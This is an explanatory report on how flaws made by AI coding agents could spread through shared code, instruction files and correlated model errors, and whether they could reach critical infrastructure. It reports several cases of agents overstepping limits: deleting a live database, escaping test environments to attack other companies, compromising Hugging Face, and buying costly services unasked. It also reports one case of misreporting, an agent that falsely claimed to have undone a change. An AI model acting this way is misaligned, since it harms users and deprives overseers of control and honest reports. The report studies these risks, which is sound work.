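# Could failures of AI coding agents reach critical infrastructure software?

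## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI coding agent is a system, built on a large language model, that reads a software project, edits its files, runs commands and submits the changes with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Earlier coding assistants completed the line a programmer was typing, whereas an agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug or setting up a database, and works until it reports the task done. Two common examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

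Agents already write a large share of new software. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used such agents at work every day, and a report from Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. Some software runs clouds, power grids, transport and hospitals, or supports the software that does. Agents read existing code before they write new code, so one agent can copy another's mistake. The question is whether mistakes that spread this way could reach infrastructure, and whether they would then do physical or economy-wide harm or only be expensive to fix.

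### One change, from request to production

Suppose a developer at a hospital supplier asks an agent to add a page where staff can download old lab reports. The project lives in a repository, a shared collection of code and configuration files that also holds the history of changes. The agent looks for a file, often AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with the team's instructions for agents. It searches for related code and opens an existing page for downloading invoices. Whatever it opens becomes part of its context, the text from which the underlying model produces its next step. Then it writes the new page, builds the program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again.

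Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect. A reviewer reads it, and a maintainer, who has authority to accept changes into the project and release it, merges the change into the shared code. Deployment then puts the new version on the machines that do the work. Careful teams use a staged rollout, releasing the change to a few machines first and to the rest only if no fault appears. They also keep a rollback ready to return the system to an earlier version that worked.

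Any of these steps can stop a bad change, but any of them may be weak or missing. Sun and colleagues describe developers reviewing a falling share of agents' changes, because agents produce more code than people can read. Some agents bypass these steps altogether, because they have credentials that let them run commands directly on live systems. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, see agents' shift from suggesting code to executing actions as the main source of the failures they study. In one of their cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services, without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

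### A mistake that spreads, and an attack

A codebase-mediated failure is one that passes from one agent to another through code, configuration or instruction files that both use. For example, suppose an agent working on a C program adds a function that copies incoming data into a fixed-size block of memory, but omits the bounds check, the line that confirms the data will fit. The tests pass because the test data is short. A month later, a second agent that has never exchanged a message with the first gets a similar job elsewhere in the project. It finds the first function and follows it, so it omits the check too. An over-long input can now overwrite memory in two places, and the next agent to search the repository will find two bad examples.

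Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy flaws from existing code by giving them identical tasks and varying only whether similar code nearby was safe. The agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the nearby code was unsafe. The experiments do not establish how often an earlier agent, rather than a person, introduced the flaw. This probably makes little difference to whether an agent copies it, since the code is the same either way.

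The missing check is also a latent defect, which is a deployed fault that causes no failure until particular conditions arise, in this case an over-long input. Latent defects can remain in software for years, and more can accumulate without anyone noticing a problem.

Al Hasan and Biswas use the term "operational safety" for failures like the one in this example, which arise while an agent is doing ordinary, well-intentioned work. They screened 16,586 problem reports that users had filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand, 326 of which they rated high or critical in severity. People file reports when something has gone badly wrong, so these figures show the range and severity of the failures but are little help in estimating how often an average task ends in one.

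In an attack, someone deliberately plants flawed code where agents will read and copy it. Sun and colleagues excluded such attacks from their study but noted that the attacks would exploit the same mechanism. Al Hasan and Biswas mention both a mistake and an attack. An agent from the company Replit mistakenly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. In the attack, someone compromised a release of the extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, and the assistant narrowly avoided distributing unsafe code.

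This question is mainly about mistakes, though mistakes and attacks can overlap. If an agent leaves out a bounds check, an attacker who finds the flaw can choose when and where to exploit it. This case still falls within the question because the agent's error made the attack possible. Agents that attack other systems of their own accord raise a separate problem. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and carried out cyberattacks on other companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The danger there came from the agents' actions and did not require a flaw to spread through shared code.

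### Three routes to infrastructure

The blast radius of a change is how much the change can affect. It depends on where the change ends up, and three destinations matter most for infrastructure.

A core dependency is an open-source package that a very large amount of other software needs to run. A library that encrypts network traffic is a typical example. An agent's mistake leaves the project only after a maintainer accepts it and publishes a release. Other organisations then have to install that release, and the defect causes harm only if it goes undetected in their own tests and the conditions that trigger it occur in an important system.

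Another is the control plane of a cloud, the part that configures and directs the machines doing the work. Engineers often operate it through infrastructure as code, which means they write files describing servers, networks and databases, and a tool creates, changes or deletes the real ones to match. The only safeguards against an agent causing an outage may be a limit on its permissions and a person who approves the tool's list of planned changes. If those fail, how much harm follows depends on how well the operator has separated its systems from one another and whether it has backups that the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete.

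The remaining route is through operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. OT relies heavily on the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and sets outputs such as valves and motors. An engineer normally has to load an agent's program onto the controller, often after trying it on a simulation of the plant. If a bad program is loaded, operators may still be able to take manual control, and the plant may have protective devices, such as relief valves, that work without the controller.

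The routes also connect to one another. The software that engineers use to program a controller may contain open-source packages, and a hospital may keep its records in a cloud. A fault can therefore cause physical harm even if no agent has touched control code, though it has to pass through more systems first.

### What would count as a catastrophe

Lawmakers in California and the European Union have both had to define very serious harm from AI, and they went about it differently.

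The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the bar by size. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. But size alone is not enough. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

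1. giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting, with no meaningful human oversight, in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

Jefferson Public Radio's summary of the law lists weapons as an alternative to the casualties and the billion dollars of damage. The statute requires specified conduct as well as harm on that scale, which makes a large difference for coding agents. An agent that carelessly leaves out a bounds check has not helped anyone build a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone. Even if copies of its mistake caused $5 billion of damage, which is above the size threshold, the incident would fall outside the definition on a plain reading.

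The third item is somewhat open to interpretation. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who told an agent to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely claimed to have undone the change. A lawyer might argue that the agent evaded the user's control.

The damage threshold is also awkward to apply. SB 53 covers intangible property, so destroyed data could count, but its definition does not mention sales lost during an outage. The law also requires the damage to come from a single incident. If the same copied flaw causes failures at a hundred companies on different days, it is unclear whether they count as one incident or a hundred.

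California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. In November 2026 a state panel recommended covering more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposed legislation would change what companies report, but not necessarily what counts as catastrophic.

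The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". This part of the definition doesn't specify a number of casualties or a sum of money. Critical infrastructure means, roughly, any facility, equipment, network or system that an essential service needs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats "serious" and "irreversible" as separate tests, and a disruption has to meet both.

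Under the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it puts lives in imminent danger, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. Signs that it is irreversible include having to rebuild physical infrastructure, losing specialised equipment that is not readily available, contaminating water, soil or air, and losing essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably reconstruct. The permanent loss of a power substation or rail junction counts as irreversible if repair or replacement would take years. A software fault that stopped a country's trains for two days, until engineers reloaded the old version, would be serious but not irreversible.

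This wording may never legally apply to a coding agent. The draft guidance covers only what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the duties for such systems in critical infrastructure have been postponed to 2 December 2027. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that coding agents run on, have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which the guidance does not cover. The two tests are still useful because they separate how bad a failure is from whether anyone can undo it.

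The size of a harm doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. Al Hasan and Biswas reserve the top score on their severity scale for "immediate, irreversible harm", and one of their examples is the $2,400 cloud bill. That money may well be gone for good, but it is about one four-hundred-thousandth of California's threshold. Their other example is an agent that deleted 3,000 lines of working code. If the developer had already saved those lines in the repository's history, a single command would restore them; otherwise, someone would have to write them again. An outage could cost several billion dollars worldwide even if staff could restore every machine and record.

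A hospital can restore its computers after a day, but it cannot bring back a patient who died during the outage. A failure is therefore recoverable only if people can restore service, data and equipment, whatever the cost, before lasting large-scale harm occurs. How long a repair takes can matter as much as whether it is possible. For this question, a catastrophe is a failure on roughly the scale of SB 53 that people cannot undo in time, whether or not the agent's conduct appears on California's list. A $10 billion outage would not count if everything worked again afterward and nobody was badly hurt.

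### Two expectations

Some people expect the usual safeguards to fail. Reviews, tests, staged rollouts and backups work best when failures happen one at a time and slowly enough for people to respond. Agents that run on the same few models and read the same code may produce correlated failures, which occur together more often than independent failures would. An agent that reviews another agent's change may also miss the same flaw. On this view, latent defects accumulate in many systems faster than anyone can check for them, and many then cause failures at once, possibly in the tools that engineers would need for the repair.

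Others expect expensive failures that engineers will repair. Operators can halt a rollout, return to the previous version, restore data from backups or run equipment by hand, and large software failures in the past have mostly ended in similar ways. Agents may also speed up repairs by helping to find and patch flaws. People who hold this view can accept that correlated mistakes will make outages wider and more expensive, but they doubt that the damage would last.

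## How a fault passes from one agent's change to another through shared code

Both expectations depend on how easily one agent's mistake gets into another's work, and on whether fixing the original also fixes the copies. Experiments show fairly clearly that agents copy flaws from the code around them. The evidence that copies can remain after the original is fixed is much weaker, and so far consists of a mathematical model and a constructed example.

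### Copying flaws from nearby code

Sun and colleagues tested copying in two settings. In one, an agent had to write a web backend, the part of an application that runs on a server and handles its data, in a repository that already contained up to five finished backends. The new backend was unrelated to the existing ones, so the agent could have ignored them. There were 96 tasks, which combined 24 application descriptions with four programming frameworks. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing backend, both of which worked correctly. They then attacked the agent's backend, for example with inputs meant to extract records from its database. A backend counted as a success only if it worked correctly and withstood every attack.

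Three models did these tasks: GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the rate by an average of 4.4 points.

The other setting tested for memory flaws, such as a missing bounds check, in real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues picked 20 places in five widely used open-source projects where such a flaw had once existed. They removed the code at each place and asked the agent to write a replacement from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version of the task and unsafe in the other. To score the result, they built the project and ran it on an input known to trigger the original flaw. They tested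 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in addition to the three earlier models, and each model attempted each version five times.

Sun and colleagues found that all five models wrote safe code much less often when the surrounding code was unsafe. The models' success rates fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points, with drops ranging from 25.0 to 49.0 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 42.0%.

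Comparing the 3.4 and 35.4 figures directly is misleading because they have different baselines. The C and C++ tasks had no neutral version, since an agent can't complete a function without the rest of the project, so 35.4 is the gap between safe and unsafe surrounding code. The matching gap for the backends is 7.8 points. The C and C++ gap is still much larger, probably because agents had to read the surrounding code to do those tasks at all.

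An agent can copy existing code literally, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in a task from OpenSC, a project for using smart cards. The agent had to complete a function that builds the address of a new file on a card by adding two bytes to the address of its parent folder. The address is stored in a fixed-size block of memory. Another file contained nearly the same function for a different type of card. In the safe version of the project, that function first checked that two more bytes would fit, and in the other version the check was missing. The agent found the function and copied it in both cases, and the finished program crashed on the test input only when the check was missing. The agent worked in much the same way both times, and the safety of its code depended on which version of the project it was given.

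These results apply to places where a flaw is easy to introduce and the project contains something similar to copy. Such places don't seem rare. Sun and colleagues began with 1,507 documented memory flaws, 804 of which were repaired within a single function. An automatic text search found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of the 804, although some of those matches would probably be rejected on closer inspection. The flaw also has to be relevant to the task. Weaknesses in neighbouring backends made little difference when they were of a kind that didn't apply to the new backend.

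### Recognising a flaw and writing it anyway

After three of the models had written vulnerable C and C++ code, Sun and colleagues asked them to review it for bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it cited similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project as the example it had followed. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence about what caused its behaviour, but these accounts agree with the controlled comparison, in which only the surrounding code differed.

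Agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless prompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three models never did. A team could therefore catch many of these flaws with little effort by having the agent review its own work before submitting it. At the rates above, the review would still miss about three in ten. Sun and colleagues did not test how well agents would repair the flaws they found.

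Changing the original request helped only partly. Asking agents to follow the project's existing structure and style widened the gap between how often they wrote safe code in safe and unsafe surroundings to between 39 and 55 percentage points in the C and C++ tasks. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code every time in safe surroundings but only 68.0% of the time in unsafe ones.

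In the backend tasks, the warning about existing code reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code, compared with the request to follow its style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting better at telling good examples from bad.

Sun and colleagues worry about a cycle in which every accepted copy of a flaw becomes another example for the next agent. This fits their finding that five insecure neighbours did more damage than one when agents were told to follow the existing style. But each experiment covers only one agent doing one task. In a real repository, people and agents would also find and fix flaws, and the fixed code would make the next agent's work safer. Nobody has yet followed a repository through enough rounds of agents' changes to show which effect is stronger.

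### Why undoing the first mistake may not repair the code

A related problem arises when several agents work on the same repository at once. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) explains it with a hypothetical billing system. The file period.py contains a function, in_period, that decides whether a day belongs to a billing period. According to the specification, the period includes both its first and last day.

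1. Change A rewrites in_period and accidentally leaves out the last day. Its tests only try dates in the middle of a month, so they pass.
2. Change B is already in progress in the same file. It adds a function, period_length, that gives the number of days in a period, with a test that this number matches the days in_period accepts.
3. Change A passes review and merges. The agent working on Change B updates its copy of the project, which now includes the faulty in_period, and its test fails.
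4. The agent gets the test to pass by leaving the last day out of period_length as well. Change B then passes review and merges.
5. Someone notices the mistake in Change A and reverts it. The in_period function is correct again, but period_length still gives 30 days for March.

Russo calls step 4 incorporation. Change B now has its own error, which no longer depends on Change A. A third change in progress in the same file might use period_length to calculate charges for part of a month. It could then incorporate the error too, and customers would get the wrong bills.

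In this example, the revert would at least alert the team, because Change B's test compares the two functions and would fail again. The team would still have to work out which function was wrong. An agent that only tried to make the test pass could change in_period and bring back the original mistake.

When several changes fail because they all use the same broken function, repairing the function fixes them all, provided nobody has altered them to suit it. Many large outages have this form, and rollback works well for them. After incorporation, however, someone has to find and correct each copy separately. The failure may still be recoverable, but the repair takes longer and it is harder to know when it is complete.

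### When a fault keeps spreading

Russo's model estimates when this process would sustain itself. Two changes are in contention if they are open at the same time and modify at least one common file. A fault in one can then pass to the other, and the crossing probability, q, is the chance that it does. For a fault to cross, the agent working on the receiving change has to take in the faulty code and build the fault into its own work, and then tests and reviewers have to miss it. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it, gives q.

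From there the mathematics is the same as for an epidemic. A fault can keep spreading if each faulty change passes it, on average, to more than one other. Russo calls this average the branching ratio, R:

R = qκ, where κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩

Here k is the number of other changes that a change contends with, and the angle brackets mean an average over all changes. The quantity κ (kappa) is the average number of onward links a fault finds after it has arrived at a change. R reaches 1 when q equals 1/κ, so the threshold is

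q_c = 1/κ

Suppose every change contends with exactly three others. Then ⟨k⟩ is 3, ⟨k²⟩ is 9, and κ is (9 − 3)/3 = 2. A fault arrives along one of the three links, which leaves two to spread along. The threshold is 1/κ = 0.5, so a fault has to cross more than half of the links it meets to keep spreading.

Russo gives the expected number of affected changes below the threshold, including the original, as 1 + q⟨k⟩/(1 − qκ). In this case, that is 7 when q is 0.4 and about 75 when q is 0.49. A small decline in review quality could therefore greatly increase the number of affected changes in a repository near its threshold but have very little effect in one far below it.

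The formula assumes a large network with random links. If the same four changes contend only with one another, each still has three links and the formula still gives 0.5, but the fault cannot spread beyond those four.

The spread of a fault depends on how evenly contention is distributed, as well as on its average level. A fault that follows links tends to reach changes with many links, much as an infection tends to reach people with many contacts. The table compares three patterns.

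| Pattern of contention | ⟨k⟩ | ⟨k²⟩ | κ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten changes in a ring, each contending with two others | 2 | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| Every change contending with three others | 3 | 9 | 2 | 50% |
| One large change contending with nine small ones, which contend only with it | 1.8 | 9 | 4 | 25% |

The last pattern has both the lowest average contention and the lowest threshold. The threshold applies to a large random network with the same mix of changes. In the ten-change pattern itself, a fault can't travel more than two links.

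### How much agents' changes overlap in practice

Russo measured contention among 33,105 agent-written pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in 2,731 public repositories. In 1,972 of the repositories, no changes contended. Only 472 had enough contention for the formula to give a threshold. The median threshold was 56%, which is probably much higher than the rate at which faults pass from one change to another in practice.

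By contrast, thirteen of the busiest repositories had thresholds below 5%, and together they held 42.5% of all the changes. In a random network with the same contention, a fault that crossed one link in twenty would keep spreading. Ten of the thirteen stay below 5% when contention through documentation, configuration and other non-code files is excluded. However, one vendor's coding agent wrote 95.9% of the changes in these repositories, so the result may partly reflect how people used that product.

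Whether faults spread in these repositories depends on q, which nobody has measured. Russo tried to measure it by planting faults in 20 pairs of overlapping changes from real projects and replaying them. None of the pairs produced a usable measurement, often for reasons such as missing tests or tests that already failed. A more basic problem is that replaying recorded changes can't show how an agent would respond to a fault, and the agent in the billing example spread the error by responding to a failed test.

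The plausible conclusions therefore vary widely with q. If q is 0.1%, every repository in the data is below its threshold, since the lowest threshold is 0.35%. If q is 10%, about a quarter of the 127 repositories with a threshold and at least thirty changes are above theirs.

Sun and colleagues' results don't fill this gap, because their agents copied from code that was already in the project, while Russo's model covers only changes that are open at the same time. The tasks in Sun and colleagues' study also guaranteed that there was relevant code to copy. In Russo's data, 45.0% of contention links involve no shared code file, and many pairs of changes that do share one have nothing else in common. Even in a repository with little overlapping work, agents could still copy flaws from finished code into new code.

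The thresholds are rough because they are based on a single network that combines seven months of history. One change in that network has 731 links, although no repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once. The network also ignores the order of events, so it includes routes that no fault could take. For example, a change that merged in March can't pick up a fault that entered the shared code in April. But the data also leave out changes by people and faults that pass between files when code in one calls a function in another. Russo does not know whether the thresholds are too high or too low overall.

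Even if busy repositories turn out to have more failures, this model may not explain why. Reviewers with too many changes to read will let faults through whether or not those changes share files. Russo suggests telling the two explanations apart by comparing repositories with similar review capacity but different patterns of contention.

The model also covers only one repository and the pipeline that tests and deploys its code. It leaves out registries such as npm, which distribute JavaScript packages between projects. Sun and colleagues' agents wrote code for widely used projects, but they worked in isolated containers and their code never went into a release. So neither study follows a fault into deployed infrastructure. To get there, the fault would also have to get past other organisations' tests and staged rollouts.

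Agents can also influence one another through shared development infrastructure. They did so in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

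### Errors in instruction files

An agent can copy a flawed function only if it opens the file that contains the function. But agents such as Claude Code and Codex load instruction files at the start of every session, so an error in one of those files reaches every later agent until someone corrects it.

An agent may have introduced the error. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes projects in which an agent generates the file, which then becomes permanent, often with instructions that no longer apply. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had not changed since the day they were added.

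Xu and Wu tested what coding agents do with an outdated instruction file. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one set of conventions and all the existing code used another, then asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

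Xu and Wu think this happens because the underlying model receives the instruction file as an instruction, but receives existing code as the output of a tool that reads files. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of an agent. As a side effect, the model gives more authority to an outdated description of the code in the instruction file than to the code itself.

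Many of the conventions in these projects concerned style, such as how to display progress messages. Others affected results, such as whether a program stores money as whole cents or as decimal fractions that the computer must round. Claude Code was more careful with money, following the file in fewer than half of the choices about it.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found less damage from three real outdated lines in the instruction files of active open-source projects. They had two Claude models try to fix bugs in 732 runs, with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command that pointed to a folder that no longer existed, and agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with that line, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests, yet the command reported success. Agents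 nearly always noticed within a few steps and found the right tests, and they fixed the bugs about as often as with the corrected line. Another outdated line had no effect because none of the tasks required the file it named.

No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the error persisted. Agents acted on an outdated line in 133 runs, but mentioned the problem in their final message in only 21 of them. The harm was small partly because an agent usually discovers that a folder name is wrong when it tries to use it. A wrong rule about how to write code may produce no error message, so agents could keep applying it for much longer.

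Instructions for agents can also spread beyond the repository where they were written. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,171 public repositories with files that configure coding agents. Of these, 511 were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. People share skills through repositories and marketplaces, so a mistake in a popular one could reach agents working on unrelated projects. Among the other 2,660 repositories, 260 named an outside tool for the agent to run without specifying its version, so the same file could run different versions of the tool on different days. The researchers did not measure what happened when agents used the files, so it is unknown how often such mistakes spread.

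Xu and Wu found a simple remedy for outdated files. They added a sentence telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The sentence went in the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. With this sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, the rewrites stopped, and tests passed in all 160 runs.

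In those projects, however, the file was always the outdated part. If the file contains a sound rule, such as always checking the length of an input, and the existing code breaks it, the same sentence might lead agents to copy the flaw. Sun and colleagues saw something similar when they asked agents to follow existing style. Nobody has tested Xu and Wu's sentence on insecure code. Both agents reported disagreements in every run, as instructed, which might limit the damage, but only if someone reads the reports before merging the change.

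## Why many copies of one model can make the same mistake

Agents can also make the same mistake without copying it from one another. Suppose agents at a hundred companies each write a staff-scheduling program without seeing the others' code, and each assumes that a year has 365 days. All hundred programs work until 31 December 2028, then fail because it is the 366th day of a leap year.

This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause produces many separate faults. When a failure spreads through a codebase, as in Russo's model, a team can contain it by cutting the path between agents' work. The hundred companies have no such path between them, and their agents made the same error because the agents had something in common.

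Shared mistakes can come from any part of an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. Copies of an agent usually share all of these, along with the vendor's default instructions, and a single update can change them for every customer.

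Programs that share a fault fail at the same time only if they also share a trigger, such as a date, an outage at a service they all use, or an attacker who tries the same input everywhere. If the hundred programs had mishandled very long surnames instead, they would have failed on different days, and each company could have dealt with its own problem.

### What correlation does to the number of failures

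Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent maintaining their software, and each agent has a 1% chance of causing an outage on a given day. On average, ten companies will have an outage each day whether or not the agents share a model, but sharing one affects how much that number varies from day to day.

The correlation between two agents' failures, ρ (rho), is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If each agent has a chance p of failing on a given day, then when one fails, the chance that a particular other agent fails the same day is p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 1% and ρ at 0.4, that chance is about 41%, compared with 1% for independent agents.

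For N agents with the same p and the same ρ between every pair, the variance of the share that fails is

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Variance measures how much the share varies around its average. The formula adds each agent's own variance, p(1 − p), to a contribution of ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents, then divides the total by N². The result is p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero but ρ doesn't change, so the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many agents there are.

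The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the share. The table gives it in percentage points for p = 1%.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 6.3 |

If 1,000 agents fail independently, most days have between 4 and 16 outages. If their failures are correlated with ρ = 0.4, the standard deviation is 63 outages, and adding more companies barely reduces it as a share of the total.

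Different patterns of outages can have the same correlation, so the formula doesn't determine how many companies have outages on a bad day. A correlation of about 0.4 could mean that all 1,000 companies have an outage on one day in 250 and about six do on each of the other days. It could also mean that 400 have an outage on one day in 40 and none do on the other days. Both patterns average ten outages a day, but they put very different demands on the engineers, vendors and spare equipment that the companies rely on for repairs.

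### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. This agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even after accounting for company and architecture.

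The questions may explain part of this. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key would look like an error that all good models share. The 60% is also not a value of ρ, because it leaves out how often two models get the same question wrong.

Accurate models often agree because they are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured only the agreement beyond chance. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. When they had models grade other models' answers, the graders favoured models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy.

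A direct estimate of ρ comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They gave four small open models questions about common misconceptions, each with two possible answers. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for separate runs of the same model and 0.40 for different models. They converted these figures into an effective number of independent agents:

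N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of independent agents that a group is equivalent to. That number was about 1.4 for ten copies of one model, and it would be only about 1.5 for a million copies. For ten agents with the correlation found between different models, it would be about 2.2.

These correlations are probably higher than they would be for agents at different companies, because every model in these studies answered the same questions, whereas real agents do different jobs. But there is some evidence that a model's flaws recur across jobs. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) describes flaws that recurred in unrelated kinds of application for every model it covers. It reports that, with Gemini 3 Pro, particular program features came with the same hidden flaws up to 51% of the time.

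### Shared errors in code

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They then combined programs by majority vote, so one program's error would not matter if the others were right. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the reliability improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all three, the figure was 27%.

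The programs' failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allowed. Ordinary tests often leave out such cases, so shared errors may be especially common among the defects that testing misses. The twelve models included several old and small ones, and the problems were self-contained, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents working in large repositories.

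*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used a harder specification, for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Agents from five systems produced 48 programs that passed a set of 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran each program on the same million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115 inputs.

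Many of the shared failures came from one geometry error. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the circle through its corners can be far larger than necessary. Several agents made this error, in Python, Rust and Pascal programs, and the acceptance tests did not detect it.

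Security flaws overlap in a similar way. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compares automation scripts that three models wrote from identical prompts, and only three of the vulnerabilities were unique to one model.

### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its changes, or 10,000 errors in a million changes. If a reviewing agent misses 10% of errors of every kind, 1,000 get through. If the reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of errors the first agent makes, and so misses 70% of them, 7,000 get through.

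A team could easily mistake one case for the other. If it tested the reviewer on errors that people had planted, it might measure a 10% miss rate and expect 1,000 errors to remain when there were actually 7,000. If the team added another reviewer, an independent one that missed 10% would cut 1,000 errors to 100, but another copy of the model that wrote the code might find few of the 7,000, because they are the kind that model tends to miss.

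*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) attributes this problem partly to reviewers having only the code to judge by. A reviewer with a separate statement of what the program should do can at least check the code against it.

Tests of AI reviewers suggest that a reviewer's skill matters as well as its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each wrote programs for 116 contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets and returned a final version of every program. Neither could run the code during review.

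| Author | Failing drafts | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | 10 | Codex | 3 | 13 |
| Codex | 33 | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | 33 | Claude | 26 | 5 |

Claude left seven of its own ten failing drafts unfixed. This matches the 70% in the example, but ten drafts are too few to establish a rate. Codex fixed no more of them than Claude did, so those problems may have been hard. Using a different reviewer helped when Claude reviewed Codex's work but did harm when Codex reviewed Claude's.

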